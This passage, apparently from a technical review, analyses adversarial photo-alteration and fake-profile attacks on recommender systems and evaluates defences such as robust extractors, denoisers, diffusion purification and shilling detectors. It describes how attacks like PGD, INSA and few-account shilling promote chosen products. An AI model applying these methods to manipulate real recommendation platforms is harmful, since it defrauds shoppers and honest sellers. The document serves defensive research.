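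PGD, the most harmful attack, altered the images less visibly than FGSM. Merra (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, used a neural network fitted to people's judgements of image similarity to measure how different the altered menswear photos looked. With pixel changes limited to 8/255 on the ordinary extractor, PGD scored 0.69 and FGSM 1.71, where a higher score means a more visible change.

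### Did the robust extractor protect VBPR?

PGD at 8/255 raised the number of sandals per list from 0.635 to 1.574 with the ordinary extractor, an increase of 0.94, and from 0.303 to 0.625 with the robust extractor, an increase of 0.32. The defence therefore reduced the increase by 66%, but the attack still doubled the number of sandals. Anelli and colleagues emphasise the relative rise. They report that the Carlini–Wagner attack increased the category hit ratio of defended VBPR models by an average of 69%, and conclude that robust extractors do not guarantee protection.

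That conclusion depends on the value of 0.303, which looks unreliable. All five attacks on the robust extractor produced between 0.59 and 0.67 sandals per list, although the strongest caused about 85 times as much feature loss as the weakest. If the perturbations had caused the jump from 0.303, the weaker ones should have caused a smaller jump. The Tradesy results are even harder to explain this way, because the number of suits rose from 0.297 to 0.506 under FGSM at 4/255 but only to 0.473 under PGD at 8/255.

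The accuracy figures also suggest that some setting other than the attack differed between the clean run on the robust extractor and the attacked runs. VBPR's recall with the robust extractor was 0.0193 on clean photos and 0.0129 under PGD, almost the same as with the ordinary extractor (0.0127). PGD is unlikely to have reduced the defended model's recall by a third, because it changed the ordinary extractor's features nearly 500 times as much as the robust extractor's without affecting recall.

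If the true clean value is about 0.60, PGD at 8/255 added only about 0.02 places to the defended lists, and the robust extractor removed about 97% of the attack's effect. The same measurements are consistent with a defence that works almost perfectly or one that fails to stop sandals from doubling, depending on the true clean value.

Later work has not resolved this. Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021) returned to the subject in *A Study of Defensive Methods to Protect Visual Recommendation Against Adversarial Manipulation*. Merra, who worked on both papers, reports an extended version of the experiment in his thesis, with slightly revised figures. The figure for sandals again rises from 0.307 to between 0.616 and 0.688 on the robust extractor, and he does not explain why.

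The jump may be real. The altered sandal photos may share a faint pattern that the retrained recommender learns to recognise, so the strength of the attack could matter less. This still wouldn't explain the drop in recall. To check, researchers could add random noise of the same size to the sandal photos, retrain VBPR on the robust extractor with several random seeds, and count the sandals. A result near 0.6 would mean that the original baseline was wrong, and one near 0.3 would mean that the attack does get past the defence.

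### AMR against altered photos

AMR did not protect the recommender when attackers changed the photos instead of the features. With the ordinary extractor on menswear, PGD at 8/255 raised the number of sandals per list from 0.388 to 2.126, nearly twice the increase seen with VBPR.

AMR's poor protection probably has more to do with how far the attacks move the features than with Merra's explanation, which is that AMR trains on perturbed features while the attacker perturbs pixels. That can't be the full explanation, because the altered pixels reach the recommender only as altered features. PGD's feature loss of 0.135 per number, over 2,048 numbers, corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2048 \times 0.135} \approx 16.6$, and even FGSM at 4/255 moved the sandals' features by about 5.4. Tang and colleagues' best training budget for Amazon data was 1. If the two experiments scaled their features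 in the same way, PGD moved the sandals' features about 17 times as far as AMR's training did.

Retraining AMR on the altered photos adds to the problem because the model treats them as genuine and learns to tolerate small changes around their features. If an altered photo gives a sandal the features of a running shoe, this tolerance does not restore the sandal's original position.

A robust extractor should complement AMR, since it reduced the distance under PGD at 8/255 to about 0.76, which is within AMR's budget. Merra's figures allow a comparison across all three datasets under PGD at 4/255. Each cell shows the average number of promoted items in a list of 20, before and after the attack:

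| Recommender and extractor | Menswear | Womenswear | Tradesy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR, ordinary | 0.653 → 1.148 | 0.448 → 0.953 | 0.420 → 1.313 |
| VBPR, standard adversarial training | 0.307 → 0.641 | 0.521 → 0.646 | 0.301 → 0.451 |
| VBPR, free adversarial training | 0.378 → 0.592 | 0.348 → 0.641 | 0.324 → 0.533 |
| AMR, ordinary | 0.394 → 0.837 | 0.991 → 1.272 | 0.371 → 1.077 |
| AMR, standard adversarial training | 0.504 → 0.452 | 0.864 → 0.666 | 0.164 → 0.349 |
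| AMR, free adversarial training | 0.108 → 0.426 | 0.521 → 0.500 | 0.222 → 0.368 |

With AMR and the standard robust extractor, the attack backfired on both Amazon datasets but more than doubled the number of suits on Tradesy. With free training, it backfired only on womenswear. Merra concludes that combining the two defences doesn't guarantee protection.

The baselines are a problem here too. In the 2020 version of the menswear experiment, the clean AMR run with the standard robust extractor recommended only 224 different items, compared with 1,496 under PGD at 8/255. An attack on sandal photos is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

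The results under attack are more consistent. In all twelve comparisons, whichever recommender and training method the experiment used, a robust extractor reduced the number of promoted items under PGD by 32% to 68% relative to the ordinary extractor. Free adversarial training did about as well as standard adversarial training and takes less computation, so it is the better choice for a developer who has to train an extractor. With the extractor from standard adversarial training, replacing VBPR with AMR lowered the number further on menswear and Tradesy but not on womenswear. Part of these reductions may come from models that recommend the promoted category less often even without an attack, but measuring how much would require reliable clean runs.

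The robust extractors did not clearly reduce accuracy. For AMR on menswear, standard adversarial training of the extractor lowered clean recall from 0.0330 to 0.0312. VBPR's apparent 50% gain in recall disappeared in the attacked runs and probably comes from the same unreliable baseline.

VBPR may also have been poorly tuned, since Anelli and colleagues took their settings from earlier papers without adjusting them for the new data. AMR's recall on the ordinary extractor was 2.6 times VBPR's, whereas Tang and colleagues found that the two models' hit ratios differed by around 10%.

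### Other recommenders and extractors

Anelli and colleagues also tested a factorisation machine, a more general model that can take photo features as input. The attacks barely affected it, which they attribute to its difficulty using such large feature vectors. Its recall on menswear with unaltered photos was 0.0027, the same as picking 20 of the 7,371 items at random would achieve. This result isn't evidence of robustness, because altering photos can't do much to a recommender that doesn't use them.

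Attentive Collaborative Filtering (ACF), one of two models that Merra added, uses features from separate regions of each image and takes into account the items a user chose before. With the ordinary extractor, the attacks raised ACF's category hit ratio by less than 1% on average, even though they clearly changed the features. On menswear with the standard robust extractor, the ratio rose by at most 6%, without the jump seen in VBPR. Merra suggests that ACF's richer image features and its use of past choices make it naturally robust. However, his tables give only relative changes in ACF's recall, so they don't show whether it recommends well enough for this stability to be useful.

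The other added model, DVBPR, trains its own extractor on the recommendation data. The attacker had no access to that extractor and used perturbations computed on ResNet-50. These perturbations failed on menswear, where the number of sandals fell, but on womenswear the Carlini–Wagner attack raised the number of promoted items by 16%. A private extractor therefore makes the attack harder but not impossible, and an attacker with a closer copy of DVBPR's network would probably do better.

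All the robust extractors in these experiments were versions of ResNet-50, a network from the mid-2010s, so their success rates may not carry over to newer image encoders. A shop with a newer encoder would have to train a robust version of it or accept an older network's features, and either way it should rerun the test with unaltered images before judging the defence. Altered photos remain an active line of attack, and *AUV-Fusion* describes them as harder for typical shilling defences to detect than fake accounts.

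## Denoising product images before they reach the recommender

A shop that doesn't want to switch to a robust extractor can put a denoiser in front of its existing one. Because the shop doesn't know which photos sellers have altered, the denoiser has to process every photo in the catalogue while barely changing the unaltered ones.

### Compression and rounding

The denoisers that need the least computation are transformations that any image library offers. JPEG compression divides a photo into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. This can weaken an adversarial perturbation, which consists largely of fine patterns. Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to a coarser scale. Using 4 bits per value instead of 8 leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 steps apart on the original scale.

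Rounding colour values to levels 17 steps apart often fails to erase a perturbation of 4 steps. If the values are spread evenly, 13 out of 17 round to the same level with or without the perturbation, while the other 4 cross a boundary and change by 17 steps. The average change is still 4 × 17/17 = 4 steps. Since an attack adds up many small changes, much of its effect can survive. Rounding works better on a plain white background, where the values lie far from any boundary.

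Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, tested JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction on photos of products nobody had bought yet. Their insider attack, INSA, uses the trained model's user vectors to raise a photo's scores across all users. Their expert attack, EXPA, needs only a feature extractor and moves the photo's features towards those of a popular product. Both attacks altered photos by up to 32/255. Liu and Larson then applied five compression strengths and six bit depths to 100 of the altered photos and checked whether the products' hit ratio fell back to its original level. For INSA, it did so in only one of six combinations of recommender and dataset. EXPA was easier to undo, though not consistently.

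The strongest settings are also impractical. Liu and Larson expect a photo compressed to 10% of its size, or stored with 2 or 3 bits per value, to contain almost no information about the product. They transformed only the altered photos, so their test doesn't show how much accuracy a shop would lose by transforming all its photos.

Without a defence, INSA raised the share of Amazon menswear users whose top five included the average promoted product from 0.17% to 26.8% with VBPR, and from 0.13% to 74.8% with AMR. These figures assume that the product is already on each user's list of about 1,000 candidates, but a product without any sales might not be.

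Some manipulated photos contain no adversarial noise for a denoiser to remove. Liu and Larson also pasted a picture of Levi's 501 jeans, the most popular item in the menswear data, next to the product they wanted to promote. With DVBPR, this raised the share of users who saw the product in their top five from 0.10% to 1.81%. A denoiser that leaves unmanipulated photos intact would also leave the jeans in place.

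### A denoiser trained to preserve scores

Merra, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Denoise to Protect*, trained a network called the Adversarial Image Denoiser (AiD) to remove perturbations from images. AiD is a U-Net, which compresses an image and then expands it again, with links that carry fine detail from the first stage to the second. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts this estimate from the image.

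Let $f$ be the features of the original photo, $\tilde f$ the features of the denoised one, and $s_u(f)$ the product's score for user $u$. AiD minimises

$$L_{\text{AiD}} = \lVert f-\tilde f\rVert + \eta\,\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u}\big(s_u(f)-s_u(\tilde f)\big)^2$$

The first term compares features instead of pixels because the extractor can amplify a small perturbation that remains after denoising. The second term compares scores because feature distance ignores the direction of the error. For example, if a user's score is the second feature minus the first, a remaining error of (0.3, 0.3) leaves the score unchanged, while an error of the same size, (−0.3, 0.3), raises it by 0.6.

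Merra and colleagues attacked the photos of 200 random products and split them into 160 for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing. They set $\eta$ to 0 for 50 epochs and to 1 for another 50, and kept the extractor and recommender fixed. The released code is a better basis for an implementation than the printed procedure, which adds the gradient where it should subtract it and computes the validation loss on the training photos.

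They used INSA and WB-SIGN, an attack from *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) that changes each pixel according to the sign of the score's gradient. The table shows how much a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255 raised the promoted products' average score:

| Dataset and attack | VBPR | AMR | VBPR with AiD | AMR with AiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Boys & Girls, INSA | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
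| Amazon Boys & Girls, WB-SIGN | 1.85 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| Amazon Men, INSA | 2.22 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Amazon Men, WB-SIGN | 2.24 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Pinterest, INSA | 1.91 | 1.31 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Pinterest, WB-SIGN | 1.89 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

AiD reduced the shift in VBPR's scores by 31% to 83%. This comparison is fair because the recommender is the same with and without AiD. VBPR and AMR may score on different scales, so their shifts are harder to compare. When Merra and colleagues strengthened INSA on Boys & Girls, the shift rose above 3 without AiD but stayed below 1 with it.

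The effect on recommendation lists was less consistent. Merra and colleagues measured the relative change in how often the promoted products reached the top 50, then divided the change with a defence by the change without one, so 0 means complete protection and 1 means none. On Amazon Men, AiD scored 0.09 against INSA and 0.08 against WB-SIGN. On Boys & Girls, it scored 0.15 and 0.69, and AMR did better against WB-SIGN, at 0.30. On Pinterest, AiD scored 1.12 and 3.33.

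Merra and colleagues say the Pinterest values are high because the attacks had little effect even without a defence, which makes the denominator small. But the same attacks raised VBPR's scores on Pinterest by 1.9, nearly as much as on Amazon Men. The measure also ignores the sign of the change. If an attack raises the hit ratio by 10% without a defence and the ratio falls by 33% with one, the result is 3.3, the same as if the ratio had risen by 33%.

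The evidence for AiD is encouraging but limited. It comes from tests on 20 products per attack, and the denoiser had been trained on both attacks. Merra and colleagues don't report recommendation accuracy on unaltered photos with AiD in place, although preserving normal rankings was one of their aims.

### Combining a denoiser with a detector

Yin and colleagues built a denoiser and a detector that flags altered photos. The denoiser consists mainly of nine residual blocks followed by a transformer block. A residual block learns the difference between its input and the desired output, which suits the task because that difference is the perturbation. The transformer block combines information from the whole image, whereas an ordinary convolution covers only a small neighbourhood. They added it because they regard FGSM and PGD perturbations as local patterns that global information can help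 filter out. The network processes the image at full resolution throughout.

Let $x$ be the original photo, $x^*$ the attacked photo and $\tilde x$ the denoiser's output. Training combines four losses:

$$L = L_{\text{pix}} + \alpha L_{\text{perc}} + \beta L_{\text{contr}} + \xi L_{\text{BPR}}$$

with weights $\alpha$ = 1, $\beta$ = 100 and $\xi$ = 0.1.

The pixel loss $L_{\text{pix}}$ is the squared difference between $x$ and $\tilde x$. On its own, it favours a slightly blurred image. The perceptual loss $L_{\text{perc}}$ compares $x$ and $\tilde x$ at three intermediate stages of ResNet-50, which the recommender also uses as its extractor. This loss helps preserve detail and penalises changes that are tiny in the pixels but grow inside the extractor.

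The contrastive loss $L_{\text{contr}}$ trains the detector, which uses another ResNet-50 and a small network to turn an image into a vector of 128 numbers. Each product supplies four images: the original, the attacked photo, and a denoised version of each. The loss pulls the vectors of the original and the two denoised images together and pushes the attacked photo's vector away from all three. This gives three positive pairs, $S^+$, and three negative pairs, $S^-$:

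$$L_{\text{contr}} = -\ln\frac{\sum_{(a,b)\in S^+} e^{\text{sim}(a,b)/\tau}}{\sum_{(a,b)\in S^+\cup S^-} e^{\text{sim}(a,b)/\tau}}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If all six pairs are equally similar, the loss is 0.69. With $\tau$ = 0.5, it falls to 0.18 when the positive pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and the negative pairs 0.1. The denoiser can also lower this loss by making its outputs look less like attacked photos, so the detector helps train the denoiser.

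Finally, $L_{\text{BPR}}$ is the recommender's usual ranking loss, computed from the denoised photos. It penalises denoised photos that lead the recommender to rank a user's chosen item below another, even if the photos look right. AiD has a similar aim but compares the scores with their original values, so it also penalises score changes that don't affect the ranking.

Yin and colleagues trained the parts in stages:

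1. They trained VBPR for about 100 epochs and then kept it fixed.
2. They trained the denoiser for about 10 epochs on original photos and FGSM attacks, because FGSM is quick to compute.
3. They trained it for another 3 epochs on roughly equal numbers of original, FGSM and PGD photos.
4. They trained the detector for about 2 epochs on original and FGSM photos.

They mention fine-tuning the parts together afterwards but don't give its length.

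Once trained, the denoiser processes every photo. The detector then measures the distance between the photo's vectors before and after denoising, and flags the original as altered if the distance exceeds 0.2. Denoising should barely change an unaltered photo, so the distance should be small.

After denoising, an optional step shrinks the photo from 224 by 224 pixels to a random size no smaller than 212 by 212, then pads it with zeros to the original size. If the photo can land anywhere in the frame, there are 819 possible combinations of size and position. The perturbation relies on exact pixel positions, so moving and rescaling it can weaken the attack, at least if the attacker hasn't prepared for this step. Yin and colleagues found that random resizing didn't help during training, so they used it only in tests.

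### Results on attacked photos

Yin and colleagues tested the system on two Amazon fashion datasets. The attacker knew VBPR and its extractor and tried to lower overall accuracy. To do this, the attacker changed the photos of both items in a pair, within a perturbation budget of 16/255, so that the chosen item scored lower and the other scored higher.

The table shows the hit ratio in the top 10 with VBPR as the recommender:

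| Dataset and attack | No defence | AMR | Denoiser | Denoiser and random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men, clean | 0.426 | 0.427 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| Amazon Men, FGSM | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.410 | 0.409 |
| Amazon Men, PGD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.272 |
| Amazon Fashion, clean | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.466 |
| Amazon Fashion, FGSM | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.441 | 0.433 |
| Amazon Fashion, PGD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.056 | 0.265 |

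The denoiser had almost no effect on the hit ratio for clean photos, and it restored nearly all the accuracy lost to FGSM. PGD was much harder to undo. With the denoiser, the hit ratio under PGD on Amazon Men was 0.089. Random guessing would give slightly more, 0.099 (10/101), because Yin and colleagues ranked each test item against 100 random items. Random resizing raised the hit ratio to 0.272, or 64% of the clean value.

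Much of the protection against PGD therefore depends on random resizing, which needs no training. Yin and colleagues didn't test resizing without the denoiser, so we can't tell from their figures how much the trained network contributes to the 0.272. A developer should run this control first, since resizing takes almost no compute.

The comparison with AMR is also weaker than it looks, because changes to the pixels can move the features much further than AMR's training moves them. Yin and colleagues gave AMR only 5 epochs of adversarial training, while Merra and colleagues used 50.

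The robust extractors that Anelli and colleagues tested would be a better baseline because they were trained on perturbed pixels, but neither denoising experiment included one. The results therefore don't show whether denoising works better than adversarially training the extractor.

Yin and colleagues tested the denoiser against FGSM and PGD, the same two attack types they had used to train it. They trained it with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and tested it with budgets from 8/255 to 64/255. The denoiser still helped, but less so as the perturbations grew. These tests show how it handles stronger versions of familiar attacks, but they don't show how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

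### Inconsistencies in the reported figures

Some of the accuracy figures are inconsistent. With one test item per user, a hit in fifth place gives that user an NDCG of $1/\log_2 6$ = 0.387, and a higher hit gives more, so NDCG in the top 5 must be at least 0.387 times the hit ratio. For undefended VBPR on clean Amazon Men photos, the hit ratio is 0.312, so NDCG must be at least 0.121, but the reported value is 0.112. All the clean rows for this dataset, including those for AMR and the denoiser, fall below this minimum, while the clean rows for Amazon Fashion do not.

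On Amazon Men, the denoised model's hit ratio in the top 20 is higher under the FGSM attack (0.599) than on clean photos (0.556). Its NDCG in the top 10 rises from 0.129 to 0.233 under the same attack. These figures don't support the claim that the attack barely affects the defended system.

Yin and colleagues also report results for DVBPR to show that the defence works with another recommender. The DVBPR figures are about 1.112 times the corresponding VBPR figures on both datasets, for clean and attacked photos and with every defence, so they provide no independent support for that claim.

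The effect against FGSM is large enough to be worth trying to reproduce. Differences in the third decimal place between the clean rows are not strong evidence that denoising does not harm recommendations.

### Attacks that promote chosen products

Yin and colleagues also tested attacks closer to what a dishonest seller would want. Besides INSA and EXPA, they used FGSM and PGD to make the extractor misclassify products as members of the most popular category, much like the sandal attack. The table shows the average shift in the promoted products' scores on Amazon Men, without and with the defence:

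| Attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSA | 1.24 → 0.02 | 4.25 → 0.12 | 7.13 → 0.32 |
| EXPA | 1.19 → 0.02 | 5.30 → 0.12 | 8.03 → 0.30 |
| Misclassification, FGSM | 2.57 → 0.12 | 6.38 → 0.33 | 10.57 → 0.54 |
| Misclassification, PGD | 3.13 → 0.27 | 7.37 → 0.98 | 11.67 → 1.58 |

The defence reduced the shift by 86% to 98% across the tests, including those at 8/255. The results for INSA and EXPA are the best evidence that the denoiser generalises, because these attacks have a different goal from the ones used in training.

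However, the products can still enter the lists when the average shift is small. When Liu and Larson attacked VBPR on Amazon menswear, INSA and EXPA raised the average score by almost the same amount, 3.27 and 3.16, but INSA put the average promoted product in the top five for 26.8% of users and EXPA for 1.5%. On Tradesy, INSA raised the hit ratio from 0.2% to 7.8% even though it lowered the average score slightly. Yin and colleagues report only the shifts for these attacks, so their test should be repeated with hit ratios.

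### Detection accuracy and ablation

To test the detector, Yin and colleagues used a set in which about half the photos were altered. They compared it with ADDITION, a method that adds random noise to a photo and then removes it. ADDITION was designed for classifiers, so they adapted it to flag a photo if the recommender's score changed by more than 20%. The table shows the share of photos each method labelled correctly:

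| Dataset and method | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men, ADDITION | 84.2% | 90.4% | 91.6% | 94.2% |
| Amazon Men, Yin and colleagues | 88.3% | 94.6% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Amazon Fashion, ADDITION | 92.1% | 93.3% | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Amazon Fashion, Yin and colleagues | 95.2% | 96.7% | 96.4% | 96.1% |

The new detector did better in seven of the eight tests. It was also better at telling attacks from harmless noise. When Yin and colleagues added strong random noise to unaltered Amazon Fashion photos, the new detector's accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 72.1% for ADDITION.

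These accuracies would be less impressive in a real catalogue, where few photos are altered. Suppose 100 of the 110,636 photos in Amazon Men are altered and the detector is right 94.6% of the time for both altered and unaltered photos. It would flag about 95 altered photos and nearly 6,000 unaltered ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 flagged photos would be altered. A shop that removed every flagged photo would mostly remove photos from honest sellers. It could raise the detection threshold, but it would then miss more attacks. It could also have a person review only the flagged photos of fast-rising products.

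Yin and colleagues also removed parts of the system and repeated the PGD test on Amazon Men:

| System | Detection accuracy | Hit ratio in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.6% | 0.272 |
| Without the detector and contrastive loss | – | 0.166 |
| Without the perceptual loss | 85.2% | 0.223 |

Removing the detector and its loss lowered the hit ratio by 39%, which suggests that the contrastive loss helps the denoiser even if the shop never acts on the detector's warnings. Removing the perceptual loss lowered it by 18%. NDCG is 0.462 times the hit ratio in all three rows, so it adds no information. The ablation does not test the pixel loss, the ranking loss or the transformer block, so their contributions remain unknown. The complete system's hit ratio matches that of the version with random resizing in the main results.

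### Purifying photos with diffusion models

AiD and the denoiser of Yin and colleagues learn from examples of attacks. Diffusion purification can avoid this dependence, because a diffusion model learns from ordinary photos. As Wei and Fang (2025), in *Diffusion Models in Recommendation Systems*, explain, training gradually mixes random noise into an image and teaches a network to estimate that noise. After $t$ steps, the image is

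$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$$

where $x_0$ is the starting image, $z$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,n_\theta(x_t,t)\Big)+\sigma_t z'$$

Here $n_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, and $\sigma_t z'$ is a small amount of fresh noise. Purification starts from the uploaded photo instead of pure noise, adds noise for a limited number of steps, and then runs the removal process back to step 0.

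With the original schedule of 1,000 steps, $\bar\alpha_{100}$ is about 0.90. Stopping at step 100 would add noise with a standard deviation of about 41 levels on the 255-level pixel scale, while a perturbation of 8 levels would shrink only to 7.6. The noise hides the perturbation at any one pixel but, unlike the perturbation, largely cancels out across a whole photo. The protection therefore depends on the denoising process, which redraws fine detail using patterns learned from ordinary photos. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the product's real detail, such as stitching or a small logo, which the model then has to fill in from those patterns.

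*Manipulating Visually-aware Federated Recommender Systems and Its Countermeasures* (2023) applies this idea to federated recommenders, which train across users' devices without collecting their data centrally. The attacker changes an uploaded photo gradually while the recommender trains. The defence uses a diffusion model to purify every uploaded photo and help detect altered ones. Neither Merra and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues compare their denoisers with diffusion purification, so there is little evidence about which protects better.

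Attackers use diffusion models too. In *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023), the attacker picks a popular product that already resembles the target, because a less similar one would require more visible changes. The attack then moves the target photo's features towards those of the popular product, while a second condition keeps the image close to the original photo at every denoising step.

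In *AUV-Fusion*, the attacker instead changes a compressed version of the photo, guided by users' tastes, and a diffusion model generates a complete image from it in 50 steps. A hundred volunteers found the results more similar to the originals than images from earlier attacks. On Amazon menswear, the attack put the promoted products in the top five for 2.0% of users with VBPR and 0.9% with AMR.

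Neither AiD nor the system by Yin and colleagues was tested against either of these attacks. A denoiser trained on pixel noise may not recognise such smooth changes. Purification could also work poorly, because it replaces unlikely detail with likely detail, and an image from a similar diffusion model probably contains little unlikely detail.

### Running and retraining costs

A trained denoiser such as AiD needs one pass per photo. The Amazon Men catalogue would need 110,636 passes at the start and one more for each new upload. The shop can then store the features, so recommendations take no longer to compute. The detector of Yin and colleagues adds two passes through a ResNet-50, one for the photo and one for its denoised version.

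Yin and colleagues conclude that the computation their system needs grows at the same rate as VBPR's when the vectors get longer. The two could still differ in speed, and they give no timings. Convolutions at full resolution take a lot of computation. If the residual blocks use 64 channels and two convolutions each, one denoising pass takes roughly eight times as much computation as extracting the features with ResNet-50. Diffusion purification takes even more because every removal step needs its own pass. With 50 steps, the same catalogue would require about 5.5 million passes.

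The shop can add a denoiser without retraining its recommender, which is the main practical advantage over AMR. But both denoising experiments kept the recommender fixed, so they don't show what happens if it later trains on attacked photos that the denoiser has only partly cleaned. This would happen if a seller uploaded altered photos before the recommender's next update.

The denoiser needs periodic retraining because new attacks may require new training examples, and a new extractor changes the features that the denoiser has to restore. AiD's score loss also uses the recommender's user vectors, so a major update to the recommender is a reason to check AiD again. Adapting to a new catalogue can be quick. Yin and colleagues trained the denoiser for only 2 or 3 more epochs and did not need to retrain the detector.

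Creating the attacked photos may take longer than the training. Liu and Larson needed about two hours to make 1,000 INSA images on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, attacking the whole Amazon Men catalogue would take about nine days, so a developer would probably run slow attacks on a sample of products and FGSM on the rest.

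## Cleaning interaction histories and item text

Clicks and words are discrete, so preprocessing has to keep each record, replace it with another or drop it, whereas an image denoiser can adjust a pixel slightly. A mistake can remove a genuine purchase, a useful word from an honest description or a real customer's entire history.

### How filters recognise fake profiles

Before training, a fake-profile filter gives every account a suspicion score and removes the highest-scoring ones. APT and PamaCF instead leave the fake accounts in the data and change how the model trains.

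Many filters use statistics computed from star ratings. *A Robust Recommender System Against Adversarial and Shilling Attacks* (2025) lists several. Filler size is the share of the catalogue that an account has rated. The filler mean target difference compares an account's average rating for the items it may be promoting with its average for everything else. Rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) measures how much an account disagrees with other people, and gives more weight to items with few ratings:

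$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i}\frac{|r_{ui}-\bar r_i|}{n_i}$$

Here $r_{ui}$ is user $u$'s rating of item $i$, $\bar r_i$ is the item's average rating, $n_i$ is its number of ratings, and $N_u$ is the number of items the user has rated. A five-star rating for an item with an average of 2 adds 0.3 to the sum if the item has 10 ratings, but only 0.003 if it has 1,000. RDMA is therefore well suited to detecting attacks that promote obscure items. A shop that records only clicks can't compute RDMA and has to use other features, such as the length of a history and the popularity of the items in it.

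Supervised detectors learn from accounts labelled as genuine or fake. Yang and colleagues, for example, computed three features based on filler size and used them to train a version of AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules into one classifier. Operators rarely know which of their accounts are fake, so the labels tend to come from simulated attacks, and the detector may miss fake profiles unlike the simulated ones.

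Unsupervised detectors don't need labels. Bhaumik and colleagues grouped similar accounts with k-means clustering and treated small clusters as attacks. This works if fake accounts resemble each other more than they resemble real ones, but a few customers with an unusual hobby could also form a small cluster. Another method estimates how suspicious each user is from their connections to users known to be trustworthy.

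UAPD, the system that *A Robust Recommender System* proposes, uses the recommender's own predictions. During training, it gradually moves each recorded interaction $\tilde r_{ui}$ towards the model's prediction $\hat r_{ui}$:

$$\tilde r_{ui} \leftarrow \lambda\,\tilde r_{ui} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat r_{ui}$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9 and two clicks both start at 1. If the model keeps predicting 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second, ten updates bring them to 0.93 and 0.48. UAPD flags items as possible attack targets if the values of their interactions have changed a lot on average. It then excludes from later training the accounts whose interactions with those items have changed the most. The method works only if the model has not learned to reproduce the fake clicks, because the values of clicks it had learned would hardly change. UAPD did better than the other methods on three of the five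 types of shilling attack tested.

### What false positives cost

Here is an invented example. A shop has 10,000 users, and 1% of them are fake. Its detector finds 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. The second column repeats the calculation for an attacker with a tenth as many accounts:

| | 1% fake | 0.1% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 100 | 10 |
| Genuine accounts | 9,900 | 9,990 |
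| Fake accounts removed | 90 | 9 |
| Genuine accounts removed | 495 | about 500 |
| Share of removed accounts that were fake | 15% | 2% |
| Fake accounts left | 10 | 1 |

The filter removes most of the fake accounts, but more than five in six of the accounts it removes belong to genuine customers. A stricter threshold might find only 60% of the fake accounts and flag 0.5% of the genuine ones. In the first scenario, the shop would lose about 50 genuine customers and keep 40 fake accounts.

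The 5% rate is realistic. UAPD sets its threshold so that at least 95% of the normal users in a validation set fall below it, which allows up to 5% to fall above it.

Whether filtering out suspected fake users is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attack would do. In Zhang and colleagues' Gowalla experiment, each item promoted by the random attack reached only about 0.15% of genuine users. A filter that excluded 5% of genuine users would affect over thirty times as many people. It could also harm each of them more, because a matrix-factorisation model can't personalise recommendations for a user it wasn't trained on.

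The features suggest which genuine users are most likely to be flagged by mistake. RDMA is high for people who love obscure items that others dislike, and filler size is high for those who rate far more items than most. UAPD could wrongly flag the real early buyers of a promoted item, since the model is unlikely to predict their purchases. These errors are plausible given how the filters work, and a shop can check for them by comparing the false-positive rates of light and heavy users, and of users with popular and niche tastes.

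Instead of deleting a suspicious account, a shop can give it less weight in training, as LoRec does with the help of a language model. It can also keep the account out of training and then fit a vector for that user alone, with the item vectors fixed. A real customer still gets personal recommendations this way, and a fake account can't influence other users' recommendations.

### Attacks with very few accounts

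The second column of the table matters because some attacks need very few accounts. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) promoted items with fake accounts equal to 0.1% or 0.05% of the users, which on Amazon books meant ten or five accounts. They then measured how well two detectors found these accounts, using the AUC. This is the probability that a detector rates a random fake account as more suspicious than a random genuine one, and it is 0.5 for guessing.

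The published detector Catch the Black Sheep, which spreads suspicion scores through the network of users and items, reached an AUC of at most 0.22, meaning it usually rated fake accounts as less suspicious than real ones. Reversing its scores would have given an AUC of at least 0.78, but an operator could not know in advance to reverse them.

The other, much simpler detector averaged how often each pair of items in a profile occurs together across all users. Its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.72, which is too low for automatic removal when only one account in a thousand is fake. Each test included only five or ten fake accounts, so small differences between the figures mean little.

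Even a weak detector may limit what an attacker can do. When Mao and colleagues made their ten profiles less regular, the detector's AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.61, but the share of targeted users who saw the promoted item in their top 20 also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

### Cleaning a history before a language model reads it

Filtering the training data doesn't protect a genuine user whose history is polluted later. This is a particular problem for recommenders built on large language models, which receive the user's recent items in a written prompt. Clickbait can also pollute a history, without anyone breaking into an account, because users click on things they don't want.

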